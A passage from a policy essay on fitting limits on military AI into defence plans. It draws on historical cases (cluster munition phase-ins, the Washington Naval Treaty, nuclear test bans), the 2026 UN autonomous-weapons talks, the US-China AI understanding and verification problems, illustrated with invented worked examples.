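CNAS cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who doubts that a ban succeeds if the states that make or use the weapon don't ratify it, even when most other states do. By that standard the mine treaty was always incomplete, because the United States and Russia stayed outside it, though it still led its members to destroy their stocks. Whether a Korean exemption was worth accepting depends largely on how much the United States would have given up elsewhere, and American plans suggest it would have given up little.

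### A date without a substitute

A phase-in is easier to accept than an exemption because the limit is set to apply to everyone eventually. The force can keep its plan while it finds a substitute for the restricted capability. But the danger continues in the meantime, and the force may come to depend more on the capability it has promised to give up.

The United States tried a long phase-in for cluster munitions, which are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter many small bomblets. Some bomblets fail to explode at first and later kill people who find them. In 2008, as many other countries agreed to ban the weapons, the Pentagon adopted its own policy. From 2019, American forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded.

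The policy limited the share of bomblets that could fail to explode but still allowed the weapon. In an invented example, each rocket in a salvo of 12 scatters 600 bomblets. Cutting the failure rate from 5% to 1% would reduce the number of unexploded bomblets left on the ground from 360 to 72. Commanders would keep a weapon that can hit a whole column of vehicles, and civilians would face a fifth of the danger. On paper this was a good compromise, and it allowed ten years to make or buy better munitions.

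The substitutes were not ready, so in November 2017, 13 months before the deadline, the Pentagon replaced the policy. Commanders could keep using the old munitions until the department had enough better replacements, with no new deadline. The department kept a reliability standard for new purchases.

By then, a commander in Korea would have had to choose between breaking the policy and doing without a weapon in his plans. The deadline applied to him but not to the people who could have bought the replacements. The officials who accepted it in 2008 also had little reason to worry about it, since others would be in charge when it arrived. And because this was national policy, the department that had made the promise could cancel it without anyone else's approval.

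A deadline needs funding and a production schedule to support it. For the extra missiles at the imaginary port, the schedule was 22 months. Officials should work out that figure before they choose the date, and they should budget for the substitute the same year they adopt the limit. If the legislature refuses the money, they will learn early that the deadline can't be met.

Drafters can also require a force to retire its old weapons in proportion to deliveries of their replacements, so that delays weaken the limit without destroying it. Under an all-or-nothing deadline, a force with 60% of the replacements it needs is in almost the same position as one with none, and will ask for the whole rule to be dropped. Under a proportional rule, it retires 60% of the old weapons on time, and only the rest are in dispute. However, a service could keep its old weapons by ordering replacements slowly,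 so someone outside the service should judge whether a delay was avoidable, and the policy should still set a final deadline.

Restrictions on military AI would benefit from separate dates for buying and using systems. The US Army wants to field autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028. If a human approval rule started in 2030 with no earlier conditions, the Army would have at least two years to organise units around weapons that the rule would restrict. A phase-in could require every system bought from now on to have a workable manual mode, while allowing units to use the automatic one until 2030. This would add immediate costs, but it would keep units from becoming more dependent on automatic operation during the delay.

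### Judgement and control

Drafters may also avoid a disagreement by choosing a phrase that each side can interpret differently. The Pentagon's directive uses "appropriate levels of human judgment" without fixing the level, because the same policy has to cover torpedoes, missile defences and drones, and no single time limit or number of approvals would suit them all. Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 revision, told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that officials had written the policy to adapt to new technologies.

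The drawback is that even the department describes its policy inconsistently. In June a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", a phrase that usually means a person approves each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the revision, explained that the policy did not require such approval and never used the phrase. The exemptions for supervised weapons would make little sense if a person already had to approve every shot.

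The Senate's draft defence bill would put the vagueness into law. It would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but according to NOTUS it does not describe what that judgement would look like. A planner can't calculate what the military would lose under such a rule, because an officer could read it as requiring approval for each strike or only for the operation as a whole.

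UN diplomats have a similar difficulty. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, spent three years on the elements of a possible agreement. At its September 2025 session, delegations disputed the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). "Control" seems to require more than the American phrase does. A commander can exercise judgement before launch and then have no further part in the attack, while control suggests that he can still stop it. But "context-appropriate" might exempt him from that requirement when the enemy is jamming his radio.

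The definitions differ too. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of 18 December 2025, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The Pentagon's definition requires only selecting and engaging. If an analyst marks 50 enemy trucks on a map and a drone decides for itself which of them to hit, the drone selects and engages, so it falls under the American definition. But a lawyer could argue that it falls outside the UN draft because a person identified the trucks. The word "identify" might therefore exempt a large class of weapons that no one had listed as an exemption.

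The draft also opened with a phrase that limited it to situations the convention covers, which are armed conflicts. The phrase was in square brackets because negotiators had not yet agreed on it. If it stayed, the text would not apply to an autonomous gun that guards a border in peacetime.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of remarks by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. Some of the wording may have changed by then. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) said the convention's 128 members had agreed on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use. This is an advance because the members include Russia and the United States. They could agree partly because they left open whether the elements would become law.

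A usable definition of human judgement would have to specify what the person must know before approving an attack, how long the approval lasts, and whether anyone must be able to stop the weapon afterwards. Drafters could set different requirements for base defence, attacks at sea and attacks in towns, and put the numbers in an annex that is easier to amend than the main text. Such a rule would be longer than most successful limits on weapons. CNAS finds that simple lines, such as the ban on gas, hold best because each side knows at once what it may do and what the other has done. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is closer to such a line than any rule about levels of judgement, so a sensible agreement might ban those weapons and use the detailed annex for all others.

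### The Geneva conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. By August, more than 70 states, 66 of them members of the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a ban. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on binding rules. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

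About 100 countries at the conference favoured binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to a Reuters report summarised in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The members decide by consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked the proposal alone. Russia seems to have delayed the talks the most. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relies on the Guardian, describes Russia as dragging out the negotiations, which ran through the last night. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or could accept a protocol, though it probably has more reason than most to want autonomous weapons.

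AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* says the opponents' motive was to have more freedom to develop the weapons. This explanation comes from the reporters and campaigners, and the governments might describe their reasons differently. It fits the American plans, though, because a treaty negotiated in one year could have arrived before the Army's autonomous vehicles and artillery did.

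Some delegations would not accept the verb "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop" as a compromise, its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. He expected the next two years to clarify which weapons the laws of war allow states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. A state that dislikes binding rules has agreed only to more meetings, but it will find it harder to argue in 2028 that nobody knows what an autonomous weapon is.

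Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" but admitted that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted much more by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, according to Anews, and pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee only a month before.

That committee votes by majority, so its members could proceed without the objectors, as the governments in Oslo did when they negotiated the mine ban. The resulting treaty could be stricter, with no exemptions like the one the United States sought for mines in Korea. But the United States, Russia and Israel would probably not join, so the treaty would not change their military plans.

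## Changing the plan so that it needs the capability less

A government whose military plan conflicts with a limit can keep the limit and change the plan. It can do the task with another technology, or with more people or weapons. It can also change the concept of operations (how a force carries out a task) or settle for a less ambitious objective. For each option, officials need to know whether it works, when it will be ready, what it costs, and whether the legislature has approved the money.

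The imaginary port has to protect its fuel tanks from raids of 100 drones, starting in 18 months. (All the numbers here are invented.) Under an approval rule, 20 of the drones would get past the guns. The port has 20 tanks and can keep working with 12.

| Alternative | Does it work? | Ready in | Price | Funded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel nets over the tanks | Stops 15 of the 20 drones | 8 months | $6 million | Yes |
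| Two more operators on duty at all times | Stops all 20 | 14 months | $1.5 million a year | No |
| Many small tanks spread over a wide area | Each hit destroys less fuel | 30 months | $40 million | No |
| Accept losing up to eight tanks | Only together with the nets | Now | Nothing | Not needed |

With the nets alone, the port could lose five tanks in each raid. It would still work with the 15 tanks left after one raid, but not with the ten left after a second. Officials could therefore promise that the port will survive one raid. If they want to promise two, they have about four months to find the money for the operators. The small tanks would come a year too late for this plan, though officials may want them anyway if raids are likely to grow.

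### A fleet without forward bases

The US Navy had to change its main war plan after 1922. Under War Plan Orange, its plan for a war with Japan, the fleet would cross the Pacific to the Philippines and then cut off Japan's trade. After a voyage of more than 8,000 kilometres from Hawaii, the ships would need fuel, repairs and dry docks. The obvious places for these were Guam and the Philippines, which the United States owned but had barely developed as bases.

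Article XIX of the Washington Naval Treaty required the United States, the British Empire and Japan to leave their fortifications and naval bases as they were in much of the Pacific, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong but not Hawaii. They could still replace worn-out equipment.

Japan had asked for the freeze on bases in exchange for accepting a smaller fleet. The treaty set the strength of the American, British and Japanese battle fleets at 15:15:10, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. An account from the U.S. Naval Institute explains that Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's chief delegate, wanted the freeze because an American fleet that crossed the ocean without bases would arrive weaker. The United States was therefore allowed more ships than Japan but accepted limits on the bases that would have made them most effective across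 the Pacific.

The Navy's General Board, a committee of senior officers with great influence over ship design, had opposed the cuts in battleships. Despite its protests, the final plan left the fleets at roughly half the size the board had proposed, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. The board then adapted quickly. It wrote "U.S. Naval Policy 1922", which explained how the Navy's policy followed from the treaty, and the Navy distributed it throughout the fleet. The board intended the policy to last ten years, with annual reviews.

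The historian John Kuehn argues in his book *Agents of Innovation*, and in a U.S. Naval Institute interview of the same title (2009), that Article XIX pushed the Navy to design a fleet that could operate with almost no bases on land. The centrepiece was a mobile base of supply ships, repair ships and floating dry docks that would travel with the fleet. A floating dry dock sinks low enough for a ship to sail in, then rises to lift it out of the water. The Navy also modernised its old battleships under a clause that permitted reconstruction, and its designers worked towards the long-range submarines that later did great damage to Japanese shipping.

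Some of the board's ideas failed, such as the "flying deck cruiser", half cruiser and half aircraft carrier, which it promoted but the Navy never built. But the board generally didn't judge an idea until after experiments, according to Acquisition Talk's *Agents of Innovation with John Kuehn* (2019), so a bad one could fail before it used much of the budget.

Kuehn argued against the view, which he associates with the naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison, that the treaty only harmed naval design. Pearlman (2010), in *Agents of Innovation*, a review of the book, thought that Kuehn had proved his case "hands down" and that the treaty made the Navy stronger by 1941.

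That seems to give the treaty too much credit. Congress had little interest in paying for Pacific bases in the 1920s, and little more after the treaty expired at the end of 1936. In 1939 the House voted down money to improve Guam's harbour. Without the treaty, the Navy would probably still have had no major base at Guam and would still have needed floating docks. Kuehn himself credits a shortage of money, as well as the treaty, with forcing the Navy to innovate. Still, the treaty helped planners by making the absence of bases certain, because officers who thought Congress might pay for Guam next year would have had less reason to work on alternatives.

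The mobile base worked, but it came late. Kuehn says the treaty spurred the Navy to produce the blueprint for the fleet, but not most of the ships and systems. The Navy built most of its large floating docks only after the war began. Japan took Guam within days of attacking Pearl Harbor and all of the Philippines within about six months, and American troops did not return to the Philippines until October 1944.

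By then the objective had changed too. Planners had hoped for a fast crossing to relieve the Philippines, but they gradually came to favour a slower advance from island to island, which would retake the Philippines instead of saving them. The revised plan suited the treaty and eventually helped win the war, but it was worse for the soldiers and civilians on the islands, and meeting the later, easier objective did not mean the original one had been met. The weak point was money, and Péczeli's complaint that the United States did not build even the ships the treaty allowed applies to the docks as well.

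### From test explosions to experiments

Limits on nuclear tests required an easy substitute in 1963 and a hard one after 1992. The 1963 treaty banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Before the Senate voted, *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* set out what the American Joint Chiefs of Staff would need.

They started by setting conditions for the treaty. The Soviet Union must not have an important technical lead that the United States could not overcome under the treaty, and successful cheating must not seriously change the military balance. The United States must also be able to withdraw easily. If the treaty did not fully meet the first two conditions, it had to bring enough other advantages to make up for the shortfall.

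It did not fully meet the first. The chiefs thought the Soviet Union was ahead in very powerful weapons and that the United States could not catch up without tests in the atmosphere. The Soviets, meanwhile, could probably catch up in small weapons by testing underground. But the chiefs believed the United States had enough large weapons already, and that the treaty might slow the spread of nuclear weapons and divide the Soviet Union from China. They supported it if the government adopted four safeguards:

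- an aggressive programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- the ability to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly
- better means of detecting foreign tests

The chiefs worried most that the treaty would cause "euphoria" in the West and make people less willing to pay for defence. The safeguards were partly meant to commit the government to future spending. President Kennedy gave the Senate's leaders "unqualified and unequivocal assurances", which included the safeguards, and two weeks later the Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

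Underground tests turned out to be a good substitute, so the ability to resume tests in the atmosphere mattered less. It was also expensive to maintain. In 1976 President Ford reduced the promised ability from prompt resumption to a "basic capability", and in 1993 Congress prohibited spending on it. This was sensible, since a reserve plan can end once the substitute has been shown to work. But the chiefs had supported the treaty partly because of that promise, and a later president weakened it within 13 years. Armed forces that remember this may ask for more than they need next time.

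The harder change came in 1992, when Congress stopped underground tests as well. The moratorium was supposed to be temporary, but the United States has not tested since. In 1993 Congress set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to keep the weapons reliable without nuclear explosions. Its scientists compress plutonium with ordinary explosives in "subcritical" experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. They also X-ray mock bomb cores, made of other metals, as the cores implode. They use these results and records of old tests to check computer simulations of a nuclear explosion.

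The engineers also avoid changes that would require a new test. When they extended the life of the W76, the most numerous American warhead, they kept its basic design. They did not fully understand some of the old manufacturing processes, so they copied them as exactly as they could.

Without tests, officials need another way to know whether the weapons would work. Every year the directors of the three laboratories and the commander of US nuclear forces assess the weapons for the president and Congress. In August 2024 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the programme, said there were "no technical reasons" to test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). The people who make these assessments also depend on the programme's budget, so outside review is worth having. But they could also benefit from reporting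 a serious fault, because they could ask for money to fix it.

Congress gave the programme $68.9 billion from fiscal 1996 to 2008, or about $5.3 billion a year. This overstates the cost of doing without tests, because it covers nearly everything the NNSA and its predecessor spent on warheads, including repairs the United States would have needed anyway, and does not subtract what the tests would have cost. For fiscal 2027 the NNSA has requested $27.44 billion for weapons, up from $20.38 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). About a sixth of the request, $4.57 billion, would go to research and engineering, which includes the experiments and simulations.

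Supporters and critics have long disagreed about whether the government kept its promises. Supporters could point out that between 1996 and 2008 Congress gave, on average, slightly more than presidents asked for. Critics replied that experienced designers were leaving and that the safeguards did not cover the factories. In 1963 the factories were fairly new and busy, so nobody had thought to protect them. In 2009 one still relied on a steam plant from 1954. The Congressional Research Service traced much of the disagreement to the wording, since a promise to keep "modern" laboratories sets no measurable standard. Spending is easy to measure, but it doesn't show what the government got for the money.

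The capacity to resume underground tests has the same problem. Official policy is to be ready within 24 to 36 months, but the NNSA has had no separate budget for test readiness since 2010. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants the preparation time cut to six months, according to the Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*.

Safeguards also cannot win over people who object to the limit itself. In 1996 the United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. President Clinton offered six safeguards alongside the treaty, and the Joint Chiefs supported it on that basis. Senator Jesse Helms, a leading opponent, said he had no problem with the safeguards. The Senate accepted the safeguards without objection and then rejected the treaty in 1999, 51 to 48.

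The American moratorium was still in place in the autumn of 2026. A year earlier, President Trump had announced that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, but his energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon explained that they would not include nuclear explosions (Madhani, 2025). The next budget request had no line for nuclear testing (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item*, 2026).

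The United States accuses Russia and China of conducting very small secret nuclear tests. Nobody has independently confirmed this, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and seismic data on the alleged Chinese test of June 2020 are inconclusive. On 30 September the NNSA set off ordinary explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026), so the fourth safeguard of 1963 is still in use. According to Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (2026), a senior Russian diplomat warned in November that Russia would respond in proportion if others resumed testing.

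Replacing nuclear tests with simulations has also changed who gains from the limit on testing. The United States has carried out 1,054 nuclear tests by its own count, while China has carried out 45, according to the Hoover Institution, so American simulations can draw on data from far more real explosions. Experts told Losey (2025, *Experts*) that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and could catch up. A force that prepares a good substitute first may come to want the limit more than its rival does.

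### Substitutes for restricted AI

Drones on fibre-optic cables, which both armies in Ukraine fly, are the most useful recent substitute for autonomy. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre that carries its video and the pilot's commands, so radio jamming has no effect. A pilot can therefore steer all the way to a target protected by jamming without the guidance software that other units rely on. The heavy spool reduces the weight of explosives the drone can carry. The fibre can also snag or break, and it commonly limits the drone's range to about 10 to 20 kilometres.

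The imaginary force of 400 drones made 200 hits without an approval rule but only 80 with one, because jamming cut most of the radio links. Suppose the force keeps the rule but fits every drone with a cable, and a quarter of the cables break. The 20 operators can still receive requests from the other 300 drones, and they have time to review them all. If half of those drones hit, the force makes 150 hits, which is just enough if the task needs 150. If the weight of the spool lowers the chance of a hit from 50% to 40%, the force makes only 120 and fails.

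At an invented $1,000 per spool, the cables would add only $400,000 to the $20 million cost of the drones. But drones on cables could attack only during the last 20 kilometres of a landing. A ship moving at 10 metres a second covers that distance in about 33 minutes, so the defenders would have to fit into that time an attack that they might otherwise have spread over half a day.

The example also assumes that software flies the drones and the operators only approve strikes. Most pilots of cable drones in Ukraine steer by hand, one drone at a time. If each flight lasted ten minutes, twenty pilots could make about 60 attacks in that half-hour, not 300. Cables therefore solve jamming but not the shortage of operators, so the force would still need steering software. A rule that operators must approve each strike permits such software, but a ban on self-guidance would not.

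More operators would solve the shortage, at a modest cost unless raids grew much larger. Keeping four operators on duty around the clock at each of the 250 sites that the Pentagon wants to protect against drones would take 5,000 people. If each costs $150,000 a year (an invented figure), the total is $750 million, about 5% of the $14.4 billion that the department requested for drone defence in 2027. Raids ten times as large would raise the total to $7.5 billion a year, which is hard to justify for people who would spend nearly all their time waiting.

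It might help to keep four operators on duty at a base and train 36 other people to join them when radar detects a large raid, much as a ship's cooks and clerks go to battle stations when the alarm sounds. A base could find out in a week of exercises whether this works, which depends on how much warning it gets and how well part-time operators judge targets after a few days' practice each year. The software would also have to give each operator different targets, or three people might approve the same drone while nobody looks at the next one.

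If the limit applies to large, general AI models, the force can use narrow ones instead. The guidance modules on Ukrainian drones cost $50 to $100, so recognising a vehicle on video does not require a large model. Spotting drones, predicting which engine parts will fail, and translating routine messages probably do not require one either. A narrow model needs its own training data, and someone has to retrain it when the enemy changes its camouflage. But the force can own it and run it without an internet connection, which is more secure than switching to another supplier's general model.

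Some general models do jobs that a simpler method could do. The Pentagon wants commanders to direct groups of drones in plain language, which may require a fairly large model. A form with boxes for the area, the time limit and the permitted targets would give the drones the same instructions. Filling it in would take longer, but the instructions would be harder to misunderstand.

None of these substitutes helps when a person has too little time. If a fast missile appears close to a ship, adding more officers does not help. The best partial answer is to detect the missile earlier. If it flew at 1,000 metres a second, a radar aircraft that detected it 150 kilometres from the ship would give the officer two and a half minutes. But the navy would have to keep an aircraft in the air at all times, and a submarine could still fire from close by.

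There is also no good substitute for drones that hunt moving targets far behind a jammed front. A control cable is too short, the radio link fails, and a mobile missile launcher may have left by the time an analyst passes on its position. If a rule requires approval for each strike, the force would have to choose an easier objective, such as destroying the bridges and fuel depots that the launchers need. For staff work that combines many kinds of reports, it is unclear whether several narrow models could do as well as a general one. More analysts could read the reports, but more slowly. In these cases officials should either say openly that the limit prevents them from doing the task or reconsider the limit's wording.

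### When compensation buys new weapons

A safeguards package may restore so much military power that the limit achieves nothing. The 1963 treaty gives this objection some support. Underground tests became routine, and the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, concludes that the treaty helped both superpowers develop nuclear weapons. In 1971 a Pentagon official, Carl Walske, told Congress that without the tests since 1963, the United States would have had, instead of the Poseidon and Minuteman III, missiles that were at best "a fraction as effective" against defended targets. Walske had an interest in defending the test programme, but his claim is plausible.

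The treaty still ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, and with them the fallout that had frightened the public. The underground tests used as a substitute released far less radioactive material, but they ended most of the hope that the treaty would slow the arms race. A substitute therefore defeats a limit only if it brings back the danger that the limit was meant to reduce.

Stockpile Stewardship is a harder case. The NNSA has seven warhead programmes under way, and its head, Williams (2026), told Congress in April that the agency would no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organisation. Its 2027 budget request would raise funding for weapons by 35% and for research on detecting foreign nuclear threats by 1%. The age of the weapons and fear of Russia and China probably explain most of this, so the test moratorium can't be blamed for all seven programmes. But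 the laboratories that the safeguards preserved are designing the new warheads.

New warhead designs could also undo the limit on explosive testing. The more a warhead differs from tested ones, the less the old test data apply to it, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts fear new designs will lead to demands for explosive tests. Closely copying the W76 avoided that risk. A safeguards package could apply the same restriction by paying to keep tested designs working but not for designs that might need a test.

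For AI, officials should pay only to restore a particular task to its earlier standard. They should also prefer substitutes that would be of little use if the government later abandoned the limit. If the imaginary force dropped the approval rule, the 600 extra drones that made up for lost radio links would let it make 500 hits instead of 200, while cables and operators would add no hits. A rival deciding whether to trust the limit will notice whether the force has bought the extra drones or paid for cables and operators.

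## Getting the rival to accept the same limit

A limit that would ruin a military plan may still be worth accepting if the enemy accepts it too, because the military then needs to do less. At the imaginary base, three operators can approve 45 shots in five minutes, which is too few against 60 drones. Suppose the attacker has to follow the same rule and has four operators, who each take 30 seconds to approve a strike. (These numbers are invented, like those in the later examples.) They can approve 40 strikes in five minutes, so the attacker has no reason to send more than 40 drones at once, except as decoys, and the base can stop all 40.

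This works only if the drones choose their targets on arrival. Fuel tanks and runways do not move, so an officer could approve 60 strikes on them the day before the raid, while the defenders cannot approve anything until the drones appear. The rule would then hinder only the defence, even if both sides followed it.

### When reciprocity fails

Identical rules often burden one side more than the other. In the earlier comparison of two rivals, the shared approval rule helped the force against rival A, whose drones had poor radio links, and hurt it against rival B, whose links were good. Governments can sometimes offset this difference by trading different limits, as Japan did when it accepted a smaller fleet in return for a freeze on American bases in the Pacific.

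The rival may also cheat. Against rival A, the force ended up 100 hits behind with no rule, 10 behind if both sides followed it, and 220 behind if only the force did. If q is the chance that the rival secretly ignores the rule, the force's expected result is −10(1 − q) − 220q, which is better than having no rule as long as q is below about 43%.

The force can tolerate more risk if it would notice the cheating quickly. If it finds out a quarter of the way through the battle and switches its own drones back to automatic attack, being cheated leaves it 130 hits behind instead of 220, and the deal is worth accepting unless the chance of cheating exceeds 75%. On a plain count of hits, the force should refuse the deal with rival B even if it is certain that B will comply.

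History suggests that states do respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Some governments have made their promises conditional on other countries' compliance. Before they ratified the 1925 ban on using poison gas, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would stop binding them if any one country broke it.

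Countries outside the deal are a separate difficulty. If a base in the Gulf needs automatic guns against Iranian raids, a promise from China does not reduce the number of drones the base has to stop. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles had the same weakness, since it bound Russia and the United States but not Russia's neighbours. The United States and China could agree to follow the rule only in a conflict with each other, but American crews would keep training with automatic fire, and China would have to trust them not to use it in such a conflict.

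### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The clearest and oldest promise between the US and Chinese governments is the one Biden and Xi made in 2024 to keep nuclear weapons under human control. The White House published it in a statement, and an official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial. The promise probably required neither side to change its plans, as there was no sign that any nuclear state planned to let software decide whether to use these weapons. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reports hardly any further cooperation before 2026.

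When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent, who leads American relations with China, worked on the arrangement with Vice Premier He Lifeng.

When Xi came to Washington in September, the U.S. and Chinese governments promised to hold the next exchange by November and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other.

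The understanding of 19 November is the only one of these arrangements that might limit conventional weapons, and it has no text. According to VOA, none of the written statements released after the talks included it. The public evidence for the military part is therefore what Bessent told CNBC the next day. The leaders were able to agree on a written text about nuclear war, because Trump, Xi and Putin also issued a joint declaration on 19 November that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one, as Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reported.

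Trump and Xi may have spoken only in general terms. 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, reports that Trump told NBC they both favoured at least some minimum limits on AI. When NBC asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* names officials who were present, and neither country's defence minister is among them. The list may be incomplete, but it suggests that the meeting was not about the details of a military rule.

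The Chinese account is compatible with Bessent's but does not confirm it. Xi reportedly said that AI must always remain under human control, which would apply to chatbots as well as missiles. In March, a Chinese Defence Ministry spokesman said more specifically that people must control all relevant weapon systems, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. But he was criticising the American armed forces and did not say which systems were relevant, so an American planner cannot treat his remark as a description of Chinese weapons.

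Little news of the understanding emerged in the following days. By late November neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar. Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that officials met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November for the first farm talks under a new Board of Trade. But neither government seems to have announced the AI exchange that was due by November, unless they count the conversation in Shenzhen. They have agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), and it may yet include a definition.

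### What "major military actions" could cover

Bessent gave a narrow version of the understanding, which covers launching major operations, and a broad one, which covers any military decision that AI makes. The table shows what each version would forbid AI from doing without human involvement.

| Action without a person involved | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Software orders a nuclear strike or an invasion | Forbidden | Forbidden |
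| Drones choose which ships to hit after a general orders an attack | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A ship's guns fire automatically at a missile | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Software attacks a power grid without orders | Unclear | Forbidden |
| A patrol drone sinks a coastguard boat by mistake | Probably allowed | Forbidden |

The narrow version mostly forbids things that no government has a reason to do. Both countries could keep that promise without changing their plans, so neither would face a weaker enemy. The broad version would change a great deal, but it would forbid the automatic defences that ships already rely on, unless the sailor who switched them on counts as "involved". It is hard to believe that either navy has agreed to give up those defences.

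The last row is the most worrying. A single mistaken attack in peacetime is a small action, but it could start a war, so a rule about major operations would miss one of the likelier ways software could cause a war.

Defining a "major" attack by the number of weapons would be a mistake, because a commander could split an attack by 400 drones into ten attacks by 40. A definition based on the target is harder to evade. For example, a rule might require approval for any attack on the other country's territory, crewed ships or early-warning sensors. But even careful wording can fail. Before the First World War, governments had banned only projectiles that spread poison gas, and Germany made its first large chlorine attack by releasing the gas from canisters.

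It is also unclear which software the understanding covers. Bessent spoke of "SI", short for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. The two governments agreed in September to use the term for "applicable technologies", according to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*. If simple programs are not "applicable", the understanding may not cover the $100 guidance module on an attack drone.

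### Inspections that reveal weaknesses

To check that a rival is obeying a limit, a government has to inspect the forces the limit covers, and what it learns may help it defeat them. Lamberth and Scharre quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who regard this trade-off as an important obstacle to arms control. In the drone example, an inspector might need records of radio contact and approved strikes to confirm that the drones wait for permission. The same records would show how many drones lose contact under jamming, and so how much more jamming would stop the rest.

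Suppose the force thinks rival A has a 50% chance of cheating without inspections and a 10% chance with them. It then expects to end up 31 hits behind with inspections and 115 behind without them, compared with 100 behind if there is no rule. If the rival learns enough from the inspections to cut the share of drones with a link from 40% to 20%, the force loses another 40 hits and ends up 71 behind. That is still better than having no rule, so the force should accept the inspections. It should refuse them if it expects to lose more than 69 hits because of the disclosures.

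The same problem complicated the talks that led to the 1963 test ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban needed inspectors on the ground, who might also spy. According to Daley (2026) in *Proving the Negative*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not scientific calculations. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

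Opponents of a complete ban also argued that a country could cheat by muffling a nuclear test in a huge cavern. This was possible but difficult, and each side chose the assumptions about geology and construction that suited it. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, since anyone who dislikes an agreement can always think of another way to evade it.

Limits on some weapons are much easier to check than limits on others. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use, so a country can count its rival's silos by satellite. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who enters a plant to find out what it makes will also see commercial secrets.

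The best inspections reveal the one fact they are meant to establish and little else. Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, give an example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Inspectors under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement for AI, because researchers cannot yet look inside a model and show conclusively what it will do.

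### Checking software and computing power

A country could update its drones' software after an inspection. Engineers can partly solve this problem with a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Inspectors could compare the fingerprint of the software on randomly chosen drones with that of an approved version, and they would learn almost nothing about how the program works.

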